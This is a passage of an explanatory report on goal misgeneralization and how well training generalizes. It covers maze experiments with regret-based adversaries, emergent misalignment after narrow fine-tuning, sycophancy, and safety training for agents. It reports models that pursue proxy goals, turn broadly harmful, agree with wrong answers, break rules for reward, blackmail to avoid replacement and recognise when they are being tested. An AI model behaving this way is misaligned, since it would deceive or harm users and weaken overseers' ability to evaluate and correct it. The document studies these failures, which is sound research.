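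A developer could instead try to vary whatever the goal might be confused with, but would have to know what that is. The CoinRun researchers knew the coin's position was the problem because they had set up the experiment that way. Shah and colleagues point out that people often miss the relevant kind of variety even in image classification. For example, one system for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Other features stay fixed because nobody thinks to vary them. A scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic would have had no examples of a user who wanted to avoid restaurants for fear of infection.

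Armstrong and colleagues tried to find the ambiguity after training instead. Their company's proprietary method compared the training levels with images from 50 levels where the coin had moved, without any information about rewards in the new levels. It produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the end and getting the coin, and a person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of new levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for the standard agent. The improvement depended on having images of the changed levels and on letting the agent train in them.

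It is also unclear how often goal misgeneralization happens when nobody is trying to produce it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately constructed many of their examples, though not the agent that followed the wrong partner. They suggest changing features that stayed fixed in training, one at a time, and counting how many changes lead the agent to competently pursue a wrong goal.

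## How many unusual training cases are enough

Moving the coin in 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, but that figure comes from a single game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out what determines the share of unusual levels needed, then measured that share in three maze games.

The simplest example is a version of the earlier cheese game. A mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy goal is to reach that corner. A maze with the cheese anywhere else is a distinguishing situation, because a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing. Let α be the share of distinguishing mazes in training and β their share in use. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

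### When a wrong goal passes as good enough

Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it ends with a policy whose average return is within ε of the best, where returns run from 0 to 1. By their Theorem 1, if α is no larger than ε, ordinary training, which maximizes average return over a fixed mix of mazes, can end with a policy that perfectly pursues the proxy.

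The proof constructs a policy that does whatever is best for reaching the corner in every maze. It loses nothing when the cheese is in the corner and at most 1 in a distinguishing maze, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, that is at most a tenth of the error allowed in training. Its average loss in use is at most β, so the limit is 0.002 when β = 0.002 and 0.5 when β = 0.5.

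The theorem shows that training could accept such a policy, but not that training will find one, because it doesn't account for some policies being more likely to be learned than others. Which policies are more likely may depend on when the distinguishing mazes appear. In Brown and Young's experiments, when two successive goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. By analogy, distinguishing mazes may help less if they appear after the mouse has learned to go to the corner.

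Theorem 1 doesn't cover cases where α is larger than ε, but similar arithmetic does. Suppose a policy loses the whole reward whenever it follows the proxy in a distinguishing maze, and makes no other mistakes. It can then fail a fraction ε/α of those mazes and still be within ε of the best. The table uses ε = 0.01 and assumes the policy fails the same fraction in use.

| α | Distinguishing mazes it can fail | Loss in use if β = 0.5 | Loss in use if β = 0.002 |
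|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | All | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | All | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.00004 |

On this account, no particular share of distinguishing mazes in training is enough. Once α exceeds ε, the possible loss is βε/α, so a developer can halve it by doubling that share, halving the training error, or halving how often such mazes come up in use.

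Reducing the training error doesn't help if the intended signal is unreliable. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyses a classifier that can use an intended clue or a shortcut. In one example, the intended clue is right 77.5 per cent of the time everywhere, while the shortcut is right 90 per cent of the time in training. Even with unlimited data, the classifier learns to follow the shortcut, because it is more accurate in training. It would learn to follow the intended clue only if the shortcut were wrong in more than 22.5 per cent of training cases. Whether following the shortcut does harm depends on where people use the classifier. If the shortcut is right 85 per cent of the time there, it is still more accurate than the intended clue, but if it is right only 35 per cent of the time, the classifier is wrong more often than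 a coin toss.

### Keeping unusual cases out of use

Narrow deployment keeps β low. The mouse still has the wrong goal, but it encounters fewer mazes in which that goal makes a difference. Driverless-car companies try to do the same by restricting where their cars go. If operators can keep β at 0.002, the average loss from the proxy is at most 0.002, even if training included no distinguishing mazes.

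That average can hide a single catastrophic case. At β = 0.002, about 2,000 of every million inputs a system handles are distinguishing ones. A scale from 0 to 1 also caps the loss from each of them, so if a score of 0 represents a disaster, an average loss of 0.002 could mean 2,000 disasters.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to measuring performance only against the best possible result, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do, because falling short of the best need not be harmful. They propose two other reference points. The first is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The second is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as one in which the blocks of a player's Minecraft city end up in random positions. The closer an agent's performance comes to the second value, the more catastrophic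 it is. If the first value is 10 and the second is 0, a robot that breaks a vase might score 9.99, and one that undoes most of what people have built might score 2.

This gives a better scale for harm, but performance is still an average. An agent that scores 12 in 499 cases and 0 in the 500th averages about 11.98, which counts as an improvement on 10.

### An adversary that picks the mazes

A developer can also raise α by searching for distinguishing mazes instead of waiting for them to turn up. The search uses regret, the gap between a policy's return in a maze and the highest return possible there. If the cheese is 20 steps away, the highest possible return is about 0.98, because each step slightly reduces the value of the reward. A mouse that sits in the corner gets a return of 0, so its regret is about 0.98.

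In minimax regret training, a second program, the adversary, picks the mazes where the mouse's regret is highest, and the mouse trains on those. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high in mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so the adversary tends to pick them even if nobody knows in advance that the corner is the proxy.

By Theorem 2, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average loss in use is at most ε, whatever α and β are. A policy that can see the whole maze could in principle act perfectly in every one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε on the adversary's worst choice, and no mix of mazes in use can produce more regret than that choice. With ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.01 even if every maze in use is distinguishing. If the adversary's choices produce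 0.02 less regret than the worst possible choice, the limit rises to 0.03.

This guarantee is stronger than a good average because the adversary may choose only one maze, so the policy can't make up for a disastrous maze by doing well in the others. If the policy acts partly at random, it could still have a 1 per cent chance of total failure within a maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best for every possible mix of mazes must satisfy the minimax regret condition.

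Choosing the mazes with the lowest returns would not work as well, because walls sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese. No policy can earn anything in such a maze, so it has the lowest possible return but zero regret. The researchers tried an adversary that selected mazes with low returns. For most training mixes, about 80 per cent of the mazes it kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in its usual place.

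### Thresholds in three games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in the corner game and two others. In the second game, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third is a version of the keys-and-chests game, where the proxy goal is to collect more keys than the agent needs. Its ordinary mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, and its distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests. The team varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained some agents without distinguishing mazes and others only on distinguishing mazes.

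With ordinary training, about 10 per cent of the mazes had to be distinguishing mazes in the corner and keys games, and about 1 per cent in the dish game. Each run of the corner game used about 1.6 million mazes, so at 1 per cent the agent practised on roughly 16,000 with the cheese away from the corner and still learned to go to the corner.

The simpler type of adversary drew mazes from the ordinary mix, estimated the agent's regret in each, and kept a collection of the 4,096 mazes with the highest estimates. The more flexible type, ACCEL, also made altered copies of mazes by adding or removing walls and moving objects. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variations on a distinguishing maze that the adversary had already found.

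In the corner game, every adversarial method succeeded with 1 per cent distinguishing mazes, and some succeeded with fewer. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it was highly robust in all three games at every share above zero. At the lowest share, the adversary would draw only about 16 distinguishing mazes in a run of one of the cheese games. The adversarial methods took about twice as long to run, at 80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese games.

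Longer training alone was less effective. In the dish game, with 1 distinguishing maze in 1,000, extending ordinary training beyond the usual 200 million steps gradually stopped it from producing the wrong goal. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε. But when distinguishing mazes were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training produced less robust agents than 200 million steps of most adversarial methods.

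The 1 per cent threshold also depended on how conspicuous the dish was. The researchers had deliberately made it stand out by marking its position in six layers of the agent's input, compared with one for the cheese. When they used only one layer for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing mazes were very rare. The results for the adversarial methods changed little. Ordinary training may need more counterexamples when the proxy is more prominent, so a developer can't assume that a percentage that is safe for one task is safe for another.

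### How the search for hard cases fails

ACCEL's best results relied on calculating regret exactly, which required solving every maze. This was easy when the mouse only had to reach the cheese, but the keys game required comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests. Developers usually can't calculate regret exactly, because most useful tasks have no known program that finds the best possible result, and a task that had one would not need machine learning.

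The practical version estimates regret as the highest return the agent has ever earned in a maze minus its current average. In the keys game, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing mazes have few chests, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high return in one by chance. If it has never done well in a maze, its estimated regret there is low, and the adversary does not select the maze even though the agent has much to learn from it.

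*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another way to estimate regret, which is to train a separate policy to find the best return in each level. This takes a great deal of computation. Another option is to compare the agent with existing agents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports a search of this kind in simulated football. In about 90 per cent of the situations it found, a nominally weaker player did better than the strong agent under test. Such a comparison can prove that an agent is falling short, but it misses any weakness that all the players share.

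When α was 0, the adversaries in the main experiments had no distinguishing mazes to keep or copy, and the agents learned the wrong goal. In a further experiment, the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL then filled its collection with distinguishing mazes, even though the original mix had none. This is encouraging because it shows that the cases don't have to be in the training data. But the people who wrote the editing program had already chosen to let it move the cheese.

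Even agents with good average results did badly in some cases. The researchers tested agents on one layout with the cheese in each of 122 positions. More advanced methods produced agents that coped with more positions, but some of these agents still did badly in others.

Hidden information causes a different problem. Suppose the agent can't see which arm of a T-shaped maze holds the reward, and it earns 1 for guessing correctly and −1 for guessing wrong. Guessing earns 0 on average, while someone who knew the answer would earn 1, so regret is stuck at 1. If failing an ordinary maze gives a regret of only 0.9, the adversary will keep choosing T-shaped mazes from which the agent can learn nothing. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* and proposed a refinement to deal with it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues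 therefore weaken their guarantee for agents that can't see the whole situation.

### Who can produce and score the cases

Theorem 2 covers only situations that the adversary can generate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume that anyone knows the proxy, but they do assume that the reward is reliable in situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Both conditions are easy to meet in a maze but harder to meet in the settings where goal misgeneralization would matter most.

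Language models can now help generate cases. *TRACE* (2026) includes a prompt for getting one model to write practice environments for another. The prompt has slots for the target skill, what the other model does wrong, what correct behaviour looks like, and examples of the failure. This could save a developer a lot of work, but someone has to notice the failure first. *TRACE* also aims to improve skills, so it isn't evidence that the same approach would correct a goal.

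Scoring may be the harder requirement. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that answers questions about the weather. Its developers want it to report what it believes, but they can only reward answers they judge correct. The proxy goal is to give the answer a human evaluator would accept. As long as the evaluators make no mistakes in training, honest answers and acceptable answers earn the same reward. The paper proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

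An adversary would not solve this. To distinguish the two goals, it would need a question that the evaluators get wrong, but they would then reward the wrong answer, and the honest system would have high regret by their scoring. Developers could sometimes avoid this problem with better measurements, such as those from a sunshine recorder, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever be directly observable.

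Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, relax the requirement for a reliable reward. Their adversary chooses a reward function instead of a level. Developers supply a written reward and a reference policy whose behaviour they know. The adversary can choose any reward that has a given correlation with the written one in the situations the reference policy visits. The agent trains to do well under the worst of these rewards. In five test environments, this gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that trusted a single written reward.

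The drawback is that the agent has to stay close to familiar behaviour. Its training objective subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the situations it visits and those the reference policy visits. This penalty is weighted more heavily when the correlation is weaker. The adversary can make the reward arbitrarily bad in situations the reference policy never visits. In effect, the method trains the agent to avoid unusual cases instead of scoring them, which is closer to keeping β low than to raising α.

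### Better goals and more search

Adding a few well-chosen cases partly avoids the choice between narrow and broad training. A good adversary could provide enough practice with a handful of distinguishing mazes, which is much less work than covering everything the agent might meet, at least if developers can generate and score the cases.

But the method does not discourage learned search, because regret depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. A mouse that plans its route has the same regret as one that follows rules if both reach the cheese equally fast. Training on the adversary's mazes may even favour search, since high-regret mazes include those where simple rules lead into dead ends. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured returns and did not look for planning inside their networks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

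In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, better-chosen cases lower m, the chance that a searching system has the wrong goal. For the moderately varied system, reducing m from 0.4 to 0.05 cuts the harm from 2.08 to about 0.35. But the formula uses m only multiplied by s, the chance that the system searches at all. If the adversary's mazes made a system that rarely searched before eight times as likely to search, that would cancel an eightfold reduction in m.

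A failed correction could also leave developers worse off, with an agent that is more skilful but still has the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this risk but are hopeful, because more capable AI should also make for more capable adversaries. It seems plausible that such adversaries would be better at finding and building difficult cases. They would help less with cases that people can't score, and a deceptive system would still give them no regret to find.

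## Narrow fine-tuning of broadly trained language models

Researchers trained most of the networks described so far from scratch, so they could decide how varied the whole training would be. Developers of language models rarely have that choice, because they usually start with a network already trained on an enormous range of text and do any narrow training afterwards.

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next piece of text in a huge and varied collection of documents. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to Microsoft AI (2026), pretraining, followed by a "mid-training" stage with more science, mathematics and code, gives its model MAI-Thinking-1 broad knowledge and skill at prediction.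 Neither stage specifies how the model should behave, so reinforcement learning has to teach it to reason, use tools and follow human preferences.

Hubinger and colleagues propose restricting training tasks and building narrow AI services. A language model fine-tuned only on tax questions is not narrow in their sense, because its pretraining was broad. If variety makes general machinery worthwhile, pretraining has already supplied the variety, and fine-tuning on a few thousand tax questions creates little pressure to remove the machinery. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a narrow last stage would leave s, the chance that the system contains learned search, roughly where it was after broad training.

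Narrow fine-tuning can still change how the model uses its abilities, and the change often spreads beyond the subject of the fine-tuning. The evidence comes from behavioural tests, which don't show whether the models search.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples that answered requests for code with insecure code. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. *When finetuning can open a Pandora's box of AI risk*, an account of the work by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, gives the model's misalignment rate as 20 per cent. Misaligned answers here are those that are harmful or hostile in ways no developer of an assistant would want. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

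Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same vulnerable code, but presented it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. Putting many insecure examples in GPT-4o's prompt, without fine-tuning, did not cause broad misalignment either. A model trained on 500 insecure examples, repeated 12 times, was almost as well behaved as one trained on secure code. The number of different examples seems to matter, as the number of tasks did in the regression experiments, though we can only guess whether the cause is the same.

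*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving worse answers to open-ended questions. A developer who tested only refusals could therefore miss the misalignment. This distinguishes emergent misalignment from a jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

Other researchers have produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

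The insecure-code examples fit at least two rules: write insecure code when asked for code, or be harmful whatever the request. Every example is about code, so the training data contain no situation that would distinguish the two rules, just as the mazes with red doors contained none. In the security-course version, the user wants vulnerable code for teaching and gets it, so "be harmful" no longer fits. But that doesn't explain why training on the original examples favours the broad rule, when the narrow one describes them equally well.

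### Why training favours the broad rule

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, an ICLR 2026 paper, compares the two solutions directly. It notes that experts failed to predict emergent misalignment in a survey registered before they learned the outcome. Its experiments show that a model can learn to be harmful within the subject of its training data and not elsewhere, but that ordinary fine-tuning makes it harmful in general.

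To obtain the narrow solution, the researchers added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. In one common form it is

KL = Σ p_new · ln(p_new / p_old)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Suppose the original model answers some question harmlessly with probability 0.99 and harmfully with probability 0.01. If fine-tuning moves these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 1.18. If it moves them only to 0.98 and 0.02, the divergence is about 0.004. Adding a multiple of this number, measured on questions outside the narrow subject, to the training error makes general harmfulness expensive and leaves narrow harmfulness cheap. In effect, the penalty supplies the distinguishing situations that the examples lack.

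The general solution achieved a lower training error than the narrow one, was more robust to random changes to the network, and had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text. The last result suggests why pretraining matters here. A model trained on a lot of fiction and argument presumably already distinguishes harmful speakers from helpful ones, so a small adjustment along that distinction fits the new examples, whereas "harmful, but only about code" has to combine it with a condition on the subject.

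In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a simpler way to reach the narrow solution. They tried different learning schedules for the same narrow fine-tuning, but found no strong runs that kept the model better aligned in general at a similar or lower training error. This suggests that developers can't rely on careful ordinary fine-tuning to stop a bad lesson from spreading beyond the narrow task.

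### How far the misbehaviour spreads

Misbehaviour can be broad without being uniform. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a model's misbehaviour on a question is largely predictable from how closely the question resembles the fine-tuning data. To measure resemblance, they ran the fine-tuning prompts and 822 test prompts, all of which allowed a harmful answer, through the model before fine-tuning and recorded the activity in its middle layers. They then measured how far each test prompt's activity was from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. A second model scored the fine-tuned model's answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

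Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so closer questions tended to get more evil answers. For models without the bad fine-tuning, it was only −0.07. The −0.73 figure is based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and single answers are harder to predict. The scoring was also rough, as the judge's scores correlated with people's at about 0.6.

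The format of the examples matters as well as their subject. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises, and insecure code as answers to someone seeking advice. They also rewrote odd aesthetic preferences as code, so that a question about favourite music became a request for a function that returns the favourite. Examples in the form of advice caused much more misalignment than code with the same content, and changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5 per cent on average. Most of the test questions also ask for advice or opinions, so the code examples resembled them less.

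Li and colleagues use these results to dispute the popular explanation that bad examples switch the model to an evil persona it picked up in pretraining. If a single internal pattern represented this persona, models fine-tuned on different bad data should all show it. The patterns for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but the patterns for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code pattern from the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice even made it more misaligned.

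*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports the persona explanation. It reports a pattern that four unrelated subjects shared in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model with no bad training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the pattern affects misalignment in those models. It doesn't show that all bad data cause misalignment through the pattern, so both papers' explanations could be correct for the datasets they used.

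The dispute affects how developers should test. If fine-tuning switches a persona on or off, a few general questions should reveal the switch. If the effect weakens as questions become less like the training data, a model can look safe on unrelated questions and still misbehave on more similar ones. The persona paper also reports that dividing a fixed amount of bad data among more subjects increased broad misalignment, so variety helps bad behavior generalize too.

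The size of the effect is uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but that this apparent effect was largely due to differences in answer length. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to score the same answers. The usual score can also count a general loss of ability as misalignment. The same paper's benchmark pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one and measures capability and coherence separately.

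### Confining a lesson to its subject

Developers sometimes want a model to behave in one setting in a way that would be dangerous in others. For example, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues suggest in *Selective Generalization* that a model that manages workers might need to seek a little power within that role. To study the problem, they tried to get a small model, Qwen3-8B, to give bad advice in answer to medical questions and behave well everywhere else. In this artificial test, more bad medical advice counts as better performance on the task.

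To protect the rest of the model's behaviour, the researchers limited themselves to about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, which didn't cover all the situations where misalignment might appear. Mixing these into the training data made the model slightly less aligned in general. Giving the examples more weight restored alignment but weakened the medical behaviour. They tried seven methods in all, and every one they plotted showed this trade-off. A KL penalty on the good examples and training on pairs of good and bad answers worked best. Training for longer with the KL penalty reduced the trade-off further.

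In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a model on data with no bad examples. The data consisted of problems about greatest common divisors, and in some of them a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The user was always right, so the model was never trained on a case where agreeing would have been a mistake. The model became better at mathematics, including a related operation that the data never mentioned. It also became more likely to agree with wrong answers, even on questions it had answered correctly when the user didn't propose an answer, and this extended to questions about capital cities and medicine.

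Adding examples in which the model corrected users about capital cities gave some protection, depending on the method. But for greatest common divisors, only corrections on that same topic worked. Results in this second experiment varied a lot between training runs, so the ranking of methods is unreliable.

The same pattern appeared in a toy task, where a model learned to name a colour given a point and a trigger word. The researchers then reversed the colours for words of positive emotion, such as "happy", and left the rule for other words unchanged. After fine-tuning on nine positive words, the model got every other category wrong. Adding one food word to the data corrected the model's answers for that word but for few others. With five words from another category, the model began to recover on other words too, but it recovered most slowly on words of negative emotion, perhaps because their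 meanings are closest to those of the retrained words.

These results suggest that corrective examples work better when they are close to the failure they are meant to prevent. Placing them there is easy when the researchers caused the failure on purpose. Azarbal and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who read their datasets could have guessed what might go wrong, and that subtler flaws might be harder to deal with.

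### Safety training in chat and behaviour in agents

Developers face a similar problem when they train a model on examples of good behaviour, because the behaviour needs to hold in situations the examples didn't include. Much of this training consists of short conversations, but models increasingly work as agents, which take many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether chat training carries over to agentic tasks, using a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on its training tasks. They applied standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of answers supply the score. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. The training was narrow because it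 used only chat, whatever its range of topics, and this allowed the model's behaviour to differ between the two settings. *Questionnaire Responses* adds that training on short exchanges does little to discourage bad behaviour that develops over a long task.

In *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, also from ICLR 2026, researchers first fine-tuned a model to have more than one way of responding, depending on the format. They then applied reinforcement learning on identical questions marked with one of two formatting tags. Training with either tag reduced performance with the other to zero. Their explanation is that training can change which of its existing policies a model expresses without changing the policies themselves. Because the researchers built the model to show this, the result is weak evidence of how often such splits occur naturally, but it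 does show that a high score in one format needn't carry over to another.

Safety may also be harder to generalise than skill. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that did the same tasks while ignoring safety. They used a simulated quadcopter and a language model that handled customer records. The agents copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on the training tasks, but copied the safe teacher much less accurately on new tasks.

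Slutzky and colleagues' mathematical explanation concerns how quickly the right behaviour changes as the task changes. Moving a quadcopter's target by one metre might shift the shortest route by at most one metre. With a danger zone in the way, the same move could switch the safe route from the left of the zone to the right, shifting it by twenty metres. A learner needs more examples to predict something that changes so abruptly. They prove, for a standard class of control problems, that safety requirements often raise the maximum rate of change. They conclude that training for safety on more of the tasks may not be enough, and suggest looking for task descriptions that have a simpler relationship to safe behaviour.

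Two other studies are more encouraging about safety training in agentic tasks. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), the developers' original safety training seemed not to carry over to complex agentic settings. But when the researchers added safety training in those settings, the gains survived later training for helpfulness, although earlier studies had usually found that further training weakens safety. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes tasks in which breaking a rule gives an agent an advantage but isn't necessary to finish. Agents trained on these tasks learned safe behaviour that carried over to new tasks, new wording and different permissions.

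The agents in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* could also learn to break rules, and this carried over to new tasks. Violations that increased reward could become frequent even when tasks that rewarded breaking rules were a minority of the training data. A wrong reward in a small part of a broad training distribution can therefore teach a habit that extends well beyond that part.

### Alignment lessons before fine-tuning

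If narrow fine-tuning late in training doesn't generalize reliably, developers could try to teach good behaviour earlier. Behaviour learned early might persist, much as Brown and Young's maze agents kept a preference for features of their first goal. In 2026, Tice and colleagues found that training a model on documents about misbehaving AI increased misaligned behaviour, and that training on documents about well-behaved AI might reduce it.

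OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests this idea with the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The documents include imitation news articles, textbook chapters and film plots in which an AI chooses either an aligned or a misaligned option. One copy of the pretrained model was trained on 230,000 documents with aligned choices, another on 230,000 with misaligned ones, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and question answering, and ended up about equally capable. None received safety training, which could have hidden the effect.

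| Type of test | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on similar AI scenarios | Best with good documents, worst with bad ones |
| Seven chat tests | Similar with good or bad documents on five, and no worse than with neither on any |
| Agentic tests, such as coding tasks that only cheating could pass | No significant difference on average |

The effect was clear only on questions closely related to the documents. It was smaller even on multiple-choice questions from an AI safety textbook, which were only slightly less related. In the chat tests, the good documents led to better behaviour when the model had a strong incentive to blackmail someone who was about to replace it. But the bad documents led to better answers on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Since both kinds of document helped a little in chat, OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment at all may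 have mattered more than what the fictional AI chose.

This is weak evidence against early alignment training in general. OpenAI tried only one set of documents, about 340 million tokens (words or parts of words), at one stage of training, and the researchers remain enthusiastic about other versions. They also acknowledge that the extra documents might make a model better at recognising when it is being tested. But the result resembles Li and colleagues' finding about bad data, since in both cases the training had less effect in situations less like the examples. Emergent misalignment may look so much broader partly because the questions usually used to test for it resemble the training examples more than an agent's work resembles a story.

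### Which way to broaden

The obvious response is to train good behaviour on a wider range of situations. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a 2026 essay, argues for this with the analogy of a network that learns to recognise forks. If the training pictures show forks with three or five prongs, a four-pronged fork lies between familiar cases. A six-pronged fork is unfamiliar in one respect. A two-pronged wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is unfamiliar in several, and the network is far more likely to get it wrong. According to the essay, a model trained as a chatbot and then given great power over the world is in roughly the same position as the network shown that last fork.

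The essay proposes two kinds of broadening. The first is to add the high-stakes decisions that worry developers, such as whether an AI should help a user who wants to copy it out of its developer's control and argues that this would prevent a disaster. The second is to vary the setting, length and details of each decision, so that the model learns to ignore those features. Most training would still concern ordinary work, which would keep the cost down. The essay presents broadening as one measure among several and doesn't claim that it would deal directly with learned search.

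In the discussion below the essay, a commenter objected that nobody knows which dimensions to broaden. Numerical inputs outside the training range are easy to identify, but sequences of words have no natural order. The range is also so vast that extending it slightly could spread the examples too thinly. If situations varied along 100 independent dimensions and a developer widened each by 20 per cent, the space to cover would become about 80 million times larger. The essay's author replied that the relevant dimensions are probably abstract, such as harmfulness or honesty, and admitted to not knowing how to identify them. Training for honesty might instead teach the model to be honest only when someone can tell, if it already represents that as a separate idea.

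The size of the space may matter less than the commenter feared, since some of the regression networks handled directions they had never trained on. But the researchers in the regression and maze experiments knew which features to vary. A developer training a language model would have to guess that honesty under observation and honesty in general are different directions before writing examples that separate them.

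Another commenter said that Anthropic appeared to have trained its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like these and, as a result, made it better at noticing when it was being tested. The essay's author agreed that the attempt seemed to have backfired, and suggested that the scenarios might have been too few and too similar. If a model learns that strange moral dilemmas are usually tests, its good behaviour in them is poor evidence of how it will behave in a real one. More realistic and varied scenarios might help, but they would also be harder to write and score.

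### Taking one subject out

A developer can also leave a dangerous subject out of training that is otherwise broad. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights (the numbers inside the network) anyone can download. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas.

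During this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept general coding tasks. It also trained a version with the security material and tasks left in, which allows a direct comparison.

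The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed | 81% |
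| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |

Removing the security material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but reduced the improvement over Kimi K3 by only about a sixth. The model still gained nearly 48 percentage points without it, presumably because finding a flaw in a program uses the same skills as understanding, testing and repairing one. Some security material may also have remained.

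The comparison doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed the subject from pretraining as well, because Moonshot filtered only the later stages. A model that had never read about security flaws might do much worse. It might also write less secure code and be less useful to people defending their own systems. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* lists that use among the company's reasons for releasing the weights. Moonshot would probably have to remove some of the general programming material to lower the score much further, and it kept that material because people want the model to program.

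## Driverless cars and eye screening held to the conditions of training

Moonshot tried to narrow what its model had learned. An operator can instead restrict how a system is used, so that it rarely receives inputs its training did not cover. Driverless-car companies set written limits on the conditions in which their cars may drive. Google added a filter to its system for screening eye photographs for disease. The filter checks each photograph and rejects unsuitable ones.

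### The operational design domain

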